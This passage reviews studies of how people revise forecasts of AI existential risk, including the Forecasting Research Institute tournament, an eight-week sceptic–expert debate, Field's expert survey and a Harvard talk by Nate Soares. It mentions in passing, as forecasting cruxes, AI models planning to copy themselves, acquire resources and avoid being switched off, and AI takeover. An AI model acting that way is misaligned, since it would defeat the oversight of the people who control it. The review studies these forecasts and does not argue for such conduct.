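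Low engagement probably explains only some of the stability. The institute reported that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. Karger also saw very little convergence in a follow-up project whose 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk.

The experts may not have moved further because the arguments were familiar to them. An institute employee, commenting personally, said that most of them had already formed considered views. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and effective altruists have discussed AI risk for years. The experts had probably taken the case for worry into account already, but they might have learned something from the superforecasters' objections. Their lower final estimate is consistent with that.

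The same explanation works less well for superforecasters, since the arguments were probably newer to them. But some of the evidence they heard was weak. Karger recalls that when experts defended their forecasts by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion.

McCluskey describes a deeper disagreement over how far to trust a long argument. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was another round of hype. They remembered technologies such as the internet that had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted, so by default they doubted whoever forecast the biggest effects. McCluskey was unprepared to argue the point after spending so long among people who took AI progress seriously.

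Small differences in how much people trust each step of a long argument can produce a large gap in their conclusions. Suppose the case for catastrophe has five steps, each conditional on the ones before. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance would put the probability of catastrophe at 33%, while someone who gives each step 50% would put it at 3%. This tenfold gap is roughly the size of the one between the experts and the superforecasters. If the first person then persuades the second to raise one step to 80%, the second person's overall estimate rises only to 5%, so an observer who measured only that estimate might think the argument had failed.

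The arrival of AGI is one such step. When superforecasters were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. Fully persuading them of that date would therefore still have left their estimate at a third of the experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement may not be specific to AI, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, which arguments about machine learning would hardly change.

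Pride may have mattered too. In passages from the 2025 article reproduced in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues suggest that people change their minds more easily in private, where they have no public position to defend. They concede that it may have been a mistake not to ensure anonymity after the first stage. One participant remembered anonymous usernames, so the lack of anonymity can't have constrained everyone, but another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

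### Whether they should have moved

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What happened in AI | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
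|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent evidence, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models. Still, the superforecasters would have done better on these questions by moving towards the experts, though the experts also underestimated the pace of progress.

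This doesn't mean the superforecasters should have deferred to experts in general, because the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions that had been settled. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Neither superforecasters nor experts, as individuals, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

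The group's median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Most participants would probably have made more accurate forecasts on short-range questions by moving towards the median. This is some evidence that they gave other people's opinions too little weight, though it can't show whether they did the same in their forecasts for 2100.

The correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the accuracy results don't show who was right about extinction either. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad has good reason to expect faster AI progress, and perhaps earlier AGI, but may still think AGI would be safe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most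 didn't want to change their forecasts.

Alexander, who wasn't a participant, did lower an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI after reading the results, from 33% to between 20% and 25%. McCluskey's account discouraged a larger change, because the sceptics' reasons sounded like ones Alexander had already considered and rejected.

The question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will by then, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been more accurate. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish between the two groups, because both considered that outcome very likely.

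## Eight weeks of debate between sceptics and worried experts

Some critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the two camps still disagreed because nobody had argued about AI for long enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time having 22 people debate only AI for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The two sides' views on risk barely converged, but both thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100.

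The institute considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments. They might disagree about what to expect from AI by 2030, or only about the longer term. Or they might reason differently about the future in general. In December 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of this work that covers two studies.

### How well the two sides understood each other

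In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried expert for 31. Part of the difference arose because the institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The worried experts had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for scepticism. If hearing the other side's case were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have changed theirs more.

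Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might change those views. At the end, the institute asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups' answers mostly matched. Both wrote that, on the sceptical view, extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for worry is mostly theoretical, and people would probably keep dangerous AI under control. But the worried experts largely left out one of the sceptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction, though at least two of them mentioned that putting new AI to use in the economy takes a long time.

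Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves. A stricter test would have asked people in each camp to guess which summaries their opponents had written. Still, most of these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the subject, so they had probably heard the case for worry properly.

### Whose estimates moved, and why

The institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%.

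In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can determine it. The worried expert in the middle went from 25% to 20%. If that expert had stayed at 25% and everyone else had still made the same changes, the median would have stayed at 25%. The expert's reason for the change was that relevant people had taken the risk more seriously over the previous two months than the expert had expected.

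Six worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including the one in the middle, credited the response of politicians and the public to AI, which had grown after GPT-4's release in March. The expert whose estimate fell most, from 60% to 30%, thought this response made a slowdown or halt in AI research more likely. Only one, who went from 65% to 55%, explicitly credited the project's discussions, which had persuaded them to give more weight to futures where AI takes over without killing everyone. The project had no control group, so these explanations are the best evidence of what caused the changes, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds.

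Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one didn't change and one corrected a typing error. Some changes had little to do with AI. One sceptic realised halfway through that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count, and raised their estimate partly for that reason. Another had guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that their forecast must already be too low, much as Carlsmith's argument about predictable changes would suggest, and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic", which still left it at only one in a million.

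A few of the reasons concerned how fast AI would progress. The sceptic whose answer became the new median of 0.12% had become less sure where AI development was heading, and now thought it more likely that people could build a superintelligence this century. Another went from 3% to 2%, partly because they expected the technology to stagnate as regulation tightened and developers stopped sharing their work. Including the worried expert who expected a slowdown, three people seem to have changed a belief about AGI's arrival. One came to expect more progress and two came to expect less. None of them gave dates from before and after the debate, so we don't know how much their beliefs changed.

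### Agreement about 2100 and disagreement about dates

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also surveyed both groups about the longer term. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of American economists. Participants divided their probability among 11 outcomes, one of which was that nobody would develop powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave this outcome 10% and the median worried expert 12%, which implies a 90% and 88% chance, respectively, that powerful AI will be developed by then.

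| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but few people use it | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
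| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Debate had little room to change this belief. Even a sceptic who became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 would have raised their estimate by only ten percentage points. The sceptics were also slightly more confident than their opponents, so moving towards their opponents' view would have meant lowering their estimates. The institute asked the question only once, so the debate might have produced some of the agreement. But it probably didn't produce most of it, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had already given a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100.

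Two groups can agree about how likely powerful AI is by 2100 and still expect it at very different dates. The institute didn't ask when powerful AI would arrive, but answers to the question about growth of more than 15% by 2070 suggest that the two sides' dates were far apart. The sceptics gave probabilities from 0.1% to 11.2%, and the worried experts gave probabilities from 15% to 75%. Some of this gap may reflect doubts about how quickly the economy would adopt powerful AI, but the sceptics also argued that AI still needed fundamental breakthroughs.

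The question about AI displacing humans was about AI's power rather than its ability. Participants had to give the year, if any, when they would agree that AI had become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and this point because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and governments or high costs might prevent wide use. The 405-year gap between the medians therefore reflects disagreements about politics, economics and control as well as AI progress.

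The meaning of "displacement" was unclear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether it would include people following the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into artificial intelligences. The reader suggested asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of present-day humans as humans are of field mice, which would be closer to a timeline question. The questions about displacement and powerful AI were each asked only once, in the same survey, so the answers can't show whether the debate changed anyone's timeline.

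The survey does support the idea that the two sides disagreed about the long term. "Severe harm" in the table covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The median sceptic gave this a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the median worried expert 40%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians for separate questions needn't add up to the median for the total.) Most of the remaining difference was about timing, because the worried experts expected the danger this century and the sceptics mostly later. But nobody has a track record on thousand-year forecasts, and the range of harms was much wider than in the original question.

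### Cruxes and the value of information

The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. It wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people could check who had been right. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

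A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain as well as important. An event that would terrify someone is a poor crux if they are almost sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to improve their forecast. In their example, a worried expert gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the crux event a 20% chance. The event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, while its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The average posterior equals the prior, as it should:

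0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The next step is to measure how much each answer would teach them. If a person moves from a probability p to a probability q, the gain is:

gain = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is the improvement they should expect in their logarithmic score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy, if the new probability is the right one. With natural logarithms, moving from 25% to 6.2% gives a gain of 0.123, and moving from 25% to 29.7% gives only 0.0057. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

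0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 = 0.029

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.562 on the same scale, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum possible. Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement gives nearly the same share.

The example represents a typical worried expert's single best question. The median sceptic's best question provided nearly 10% of the maximum, although their maximum was far smaller because they were already almost sure there would be no catastrophe. Both figures are probably too high. Each person's best question was the one that scored highest out of more than 30, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, so some will have come top by chance.

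### How far one crux would close the gap

One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

The institute illustrated the effect with one typical pair of opponents, whom it called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

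Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a probability of about 22% and reported that the gap would shrink by an average of 1.2 points, or about 5%, to 21.5 points. The 5% comes from their logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps in percentage points instead gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point.

Even this small reduction depends on whose probability for the crux is right. By Bayes' rule, neither Blake nor Yael can expect their own estimate to change on average. If the chance of the finding is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. The average gap shrinks only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks. If Blake's 15% is right, it shrinks by nearly two points.

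Progress in AI was often a weak crux for risk. The median person in both groups would not have changed their risk estimate at all on learning that AI systems had independently written five published review articles and five of the most popular phone apps. The sceptics also gave a 70% chance that AI would reach the project's coding milestone by 2030, compared with 65% among the worried experts. These results suggest that the two sides didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. But participants chose the questions for their relevance to catastrophe, and many of these events could have changed their timelines without changing their risk estimates. The institute didn't look for cruxes about when AGI would arrive.

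Answers to the growth question show that beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive can be only weakly linked to beliefs about its risk. Ten participants said that growth above 15% by 2070 would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. So even if a debate had persuaded everyone to expect transformative AI sooner, some might have raised their risk estimates while others lowered theirs.

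People also predicted their own reactions poorly. Worried experts often said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because political interest in AI risk was growing. They also considered a scenario with two events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried expert said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17%, lower than their estimate without such events.

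### Whom each side trusted

For both groups, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median sceptic, this was whether superforecasters would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the median worried expert, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If at least three did, the median worried expert's own estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

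Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, and expected people they trusted to recognise it, so the pattern doesn't have to be tribal loyalty. But it does limit what a debate can achieve, because only the arguments themselves can persuade anyone.

Many of those arguments rested on different ideas about how to forecast. As in the tournament, sceptics distrusted predictions of catastrophe that depended on a long series of steps. Worried experts argued that survival also required many things to go right. Sceptics also expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while worried experts pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. Each side could give good reasons for its starting point, and no fact about a current AI model would settle which was better.

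These comments support the idea that the two sides had different worldviews, but the evidence is less direct than for the other explanations. The institute noticed the pattern in what people wrote and didn't test whether they would divide the same way over another subject. It also chose participants who disagreed strongly, and worried experts who could present their side clearly. People with moderate or less settled views might have changed them more. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and none of the worried group were, so the project can't separate the effects of being sceptical about AI from those of having trained as a general forecaster.

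### Scientists who worked with their opponents

Lasting disagreement seems to be common even when opponents run experiments together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers who had taken part in such projects, mostly in the social sciences, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. When asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

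By a simple count, the AI debaters did better, since 15 of the 22 changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error. But that count includes a sceptic who went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and a scientist who had moved that little might well have answered "no". It also includes people who moved away from their opponents or responded to the news. The scientists' answers could refer to a change on either side, so the 34% isn't the share who changed their own minds. Isch and colleagues also relied on people's memories, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a joint project. Those who had given up on their opponents may have been less open to persuasion.

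None of the scientists who answered the survey said the results had favoured their opponent's theory more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but the results could also have been mixed, or scientists whose theories had done badly could have been less willing to answer. One person who had arbitrated several projects had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results so far had justified it.

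The scientists could design an experiment and see the result within a few years, but the AI debaters had mainly arguments to exchange. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that discussion alone gave the debaters little new evidence about what AI would do. Most of the institute's crux questions won't have answers until 2030.

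## A short reading for AI experts and a public talk at Harvard

Most people come across AI risk in an article or a talk, rather than by debating it for eight weeks. Two small studies recorded what people believed just before and just after this kind of brief exposure. In one, AI experts read a short passage, and their opinions didn't detectably change. In the other, an audience at Harvard University heard a prominent campaigner speak, and a third of them became more worried. These results don't establish that experts are harder to persuade than newcomers, because the reading study was too small to show this and the "experts" in the two studies were different kinds of people.

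### Four readings for AI experts

Field's survey of 111 AI experts included an experiment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. Only 87 participants continued past the reading.

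The survey software randomly gave each person one of four passages, three of which were warnings. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarised the alignment problem. Another, Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", was mostly about technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The control passage, a *Wired* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction.

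Two of the nine statements bear on when or how AGI might arrive. These were the answers before the reading:

| Statement | Agreed | Average, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else on both statements, but their averages seem to come from only seven people (all nine are multiples of one-seventh).

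After the reading, people agreed slightly more that researchers should worry about catastrophe and slightly less that the risks are overstated, but Field found no statistically significant change on these or the other statements. The type of passage also made little difference, and people responded to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario much as they did to the news article.

### What 87 readers could reveal

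A null result is only informative if the study would probably have found a real effect. With 87 people and four passages, each passage had about 22 readers. To find out whether a warning changed minds, we compare the average change among its readers with the average change among those who read the news article. The smallest difference that such a comparison would reliably find is:

2.8 × SD × √(2 − 2r) × √(2/n)

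SD is the standard deviation of people's answers, n is the number of people per group, and r is the correlation between their answers before and after. A higher r means less noise in the changes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) works through a medical example with the same two numbers.

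Answers to the "too far away" statement had a standard deviation of 1.31. If we assume a correlation of 0.8, the result is:

2.8 × 1.31 × √0.4 × √(2/22) = 0.70

So a warning would have had to move its readers about 0.7 points further than the news article did. If each reader moved at most one step, such as from "agree" to "neutral", and the control group didn't move, about 15 of the 22 readers would have had to change their answer in the same direction. Few five-minute readings are that persuasive. If the true difference had been 0.3 points, the study would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting it.

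The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and it may be too high. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) found an average correlation of 0.50 in 20 medical trials, which would raise the smallest detectable difference to 1.1 points. But those patients answered again at least a week later, often after treatment, while Field's experts answered twice in one sitting. With a correlation of 0.8, combining the three warnings into a single group of about 65 readers lowers the smallest detectable difference only a little, from 0.70 to 0.57 points.

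Asking people twice was still sensible. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) compared asking twice with asking only afterwards in six experiments with 13,163 Americans. Asking beforehand made the measured effects slightly smaller, perhaps because people like to be consistent, but the gain in precision usually outweighed this bias. The paper also cites an estimate that detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 1,000 people if researchers ask only afterwards, and 200 to 600 if they ask twice. On Field's statement, a fifth of a standard deviation is about a quarter of a point. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small would take about 157 readers per passage, or roughly 630 in all.

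### Whether the experts were defensive

Field suggests that people may be defensive and struggle to update their beliefs, and takes the similar reactions to very different passages as a sign of firm worldviews. Both ideas could be true, but groups of 22 would often react similarly even if the passages had different effects. If a warning and the news article had produced the same average change in the sample, their true effects could still have differed by nearly half a point in either direction.

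Field asked readers whether the arguments and evidence in the passages were plausible and convincing. The ratings were generally favourable, and Russell's passage was rated highest. Readers could find a passage convincing without changing their answers if they already agreed with it. Before reading anything, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most people could not move much further towards agreement with that statement.

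Most readers had little reason to change their timelines. Russell's passage was about alignment, which has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, and an essay from 2000 can't contain news about recent AI progress. Only Aschenbrenner's passage seems to have included an argument that AGI will arrive early, so perhaps 22 people in the study read anything that should have changed when they expected it.

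Some readers rejected that sort of argument outright. Asked what was most implausible about the reading, one complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and added, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The respondent pointed out that if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued for ever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length, and said that AI progress might also reach a plateau. Another compared the passage to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument that computers will match human intelligence once chips have as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

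The tone is defensive, but the objection has merit. A trend can continue for decades and then stop, and a person who thinks AI is about to reach its limits should give a rising graph little weight. But the respondent goes too far in concluding that trends can't be used for prediction at all. People who expect AGI to be far away also rely on a view of how fast AI will improve, and past progress is one of the few things they can check it against.

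To test for defensiveness, Field would also have needed an equally well-argued passage saying that AGI is far off, to see whether doubters accepted it more readily. Field did ask when people *wanted* AGI to be built, from "never" to "as fast as possible", which may indicate motive. Field calls these answers timelines, but they are preferences, not forecasts. People who wanted AGI soon were much more likely than those who never wanted it to think we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. This could be wishful thinking, but people who believe AI will be easy to switch off also have less reason to delay it.

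### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and 13 minutes answering the audience's questions. Kestin raised objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models might be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people value, because they learned from human writing.

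Kestin and Soares (2026) report an anonymous poll of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attendees gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk.

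The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because just a few people changing their answers can move the median a whole band. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one.

The movement was concentrated among people who knew less about the subject:

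| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little raised their estimates (one more person had heard nothing at all). The group's average rose by 12 points, so those nine must have gone up by about 20 points on average. Going from 50% to 70% is the right response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That is a strong reaction to a speaker who has spent years choosing the best arguments for one side, although newcomers may well have been hearing good arguments for the first time.

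Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. But only two of the ten experts moved. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of ten would move up, so we can't tell from these data whether experts react differently from other well-informed people.

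### How much of the rise to credit to the arguments

The event had no control group, but this matters less than it did for Gates's interviews or the forecasting tournament, where months passed between some of the questions, because little outside news could have reached the audience in an hour. Random changes in people's answers can't explain the result either, since they should have produced about as many falls as rises. But a control group would have shown how far an audience's answers rise when people simply spend an hour thinking about extinction, or when they guess what the speaker hopes to see.

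Demand effects are possible when the speaker has just spent an hour arguing that everyone could die. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and note that anonymity should have reduced it. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence from experimental economics and concluded that the potential impact of these effects is limited, but few of those experiments resemble a public lecture on extinction. Demand effects would also have to be stronger among newcomers to explain the gradient in the table. This is plausible, because people who know little about a subject may be more willing to give the answer that an authority seems to want.

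Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. That may be so, but people who wanted to please the speaker could also have claimed to be more confident.

Soares is a campaigner who co-wrote this study of his own talk, and he would have had less reason to publish it if the talk had failed. This is a reason to be somewhat more cautious about the headline figures. Still, the article reports the downward movement among experts, which doesn't help Soares's case, and gives enough detail for readers to check its main claims.

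The organisers asked people to rate their familiarity only after the event, so part of the gradient could reflect how people reacted to the talk rather than what they knew beforehand. Someone who found the talk startling might have decided that they had previously known only "a little", while someone who found nothing new in it might have said "a great deal". Asking about familiarity in the first poll would have avoided this.

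Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered the first poll would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and 73% would not have changed their minds.

The audience wasn't typical of the public either. The event notice, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), said that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction", so people who found the idea absurd had little reason to come. Before the talk, 93% of those polled agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 people at the talk were undergraduates.

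A different format might have produced the opposite result. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a public debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, with two prominent researchers on each side. The vote moved three points towards the sceptics. This is weak evidence, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so different people may have answered. But the sceptics at the Munk debate could defend their own case, whereas at Harvard a moderator raised the objections and a committed advocate answered them.

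### What the audience may have concluded about arrival

Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether or when the audience expected AGI or superintelligence, though the talk included some evidence about whether or when either might arrive. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), an article in The Tech, a student newspaper at MIT, Soares showed headlines about AI models winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that a sufficiently capable system could improve itself very quickly. But he gave no date, and said he didn't know "how long it will take to get to the really smart AIs".

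The risk question had no deadline, so the answers couldn't show whether attendees had changed their minds about when superintelligence would arrive. Suppose an attendee was certain that superintelligence would arrive eventually and gave it a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the talk moved their expected date from 2090 to 2040, they should still have answered 50%.

We can infer something from the answers about *whether* people expected superintelligence. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, anyone who gives catastrophe a 60% chance must, to be consistent, give superintelligence at least a 60% chance of arriving. By the end, at least half of the 89 people were in the 60–80% band or higher, so at least half must have thought superintelligence more likely than not, assuming that companies carried on unimpeded. Many of them probably thought so beforehand, and we can't tell from the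 poll whether any of the rise came from people who had changed their minds about whether superintelligence would arrive.

### Experts in AI and experts in AI risk

The two studies used the word "expert" differently. Field's experts knew machine learning, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the shutdown argument that Gates put to researchers. At Harvard, "expert level" was people's own rating of how much they had heard or read about arguments for existential risk. A professor of computer vision who had never followed the debate would count as an expert in Field's survey but a newcomer at Harvard.

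If people change their minds because the arguments are new to them, many of Field's experts should have changed theirs. Suppose they had responded like the Harvard newcomers, with 60% of those who read a warning moving one point towards concern and nobody in the control group moving. The groups would then have differed by 0.6 points, a difference Field's study would have missed about a third of the time. Any real effect of five minutes of reading was probably smaller than the effect of an hour with Soares, and so easier to miss. The two results are therefore compatible with experts and newcomers reacting in much the same way to arguments they haven't met before.

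The results are also compatible with a real difference. AI researchers may know more about the limits of current systems, or may dislike the suggestion that their work is dangerous. The well-read people at Harvard may have absorbed the arguments years before, or may have stopped listening. An argument new to everyone would be a better test, because people who had absorbed the old ones should still respond to it.

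Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, since experts less familiar with safety concepts tended to be less worried. The Harvard audience didn't show this pattern. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave similar estimates to people who had read little. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates tended to be higher. Either the newcomers learned something from the talk that the better-read people had missed, or they hadn't yet heard some of the objections. In the second case, their estimates may have fallen as they read more, but Kestin and Soares polled them only that evening.

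## Experiments that gave the public risk arguments or arrival dates

Kestin and Soares polled people who had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. Other researchers have recruited members of the public online, given them something short to read, and recorded their answers. Most of these experiments measured risk estimates or worry. In one experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people a year in which transformative AI was forecast to arrive, then asked when they expected AI to automate jobs. The year people read had little effect on the dates they gave. In the largest test of single arguments about risk, most people's risk estimates didn't change either.

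### Ten arguments and a decoy about music

In September 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The post describes four polls that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran on about 570 people in the United States, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts recruited the participants through the survey platform Positly. Participants said how likely they thought very advanced AI, if developed, was to make humanity go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the risk question again.

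Ten of the texts were real arguments, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out as short chains of steps. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, and so AI will dominate us. The eleventh text was a control, which Grace and Young introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

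| Text | Main claim | Rank for raising risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
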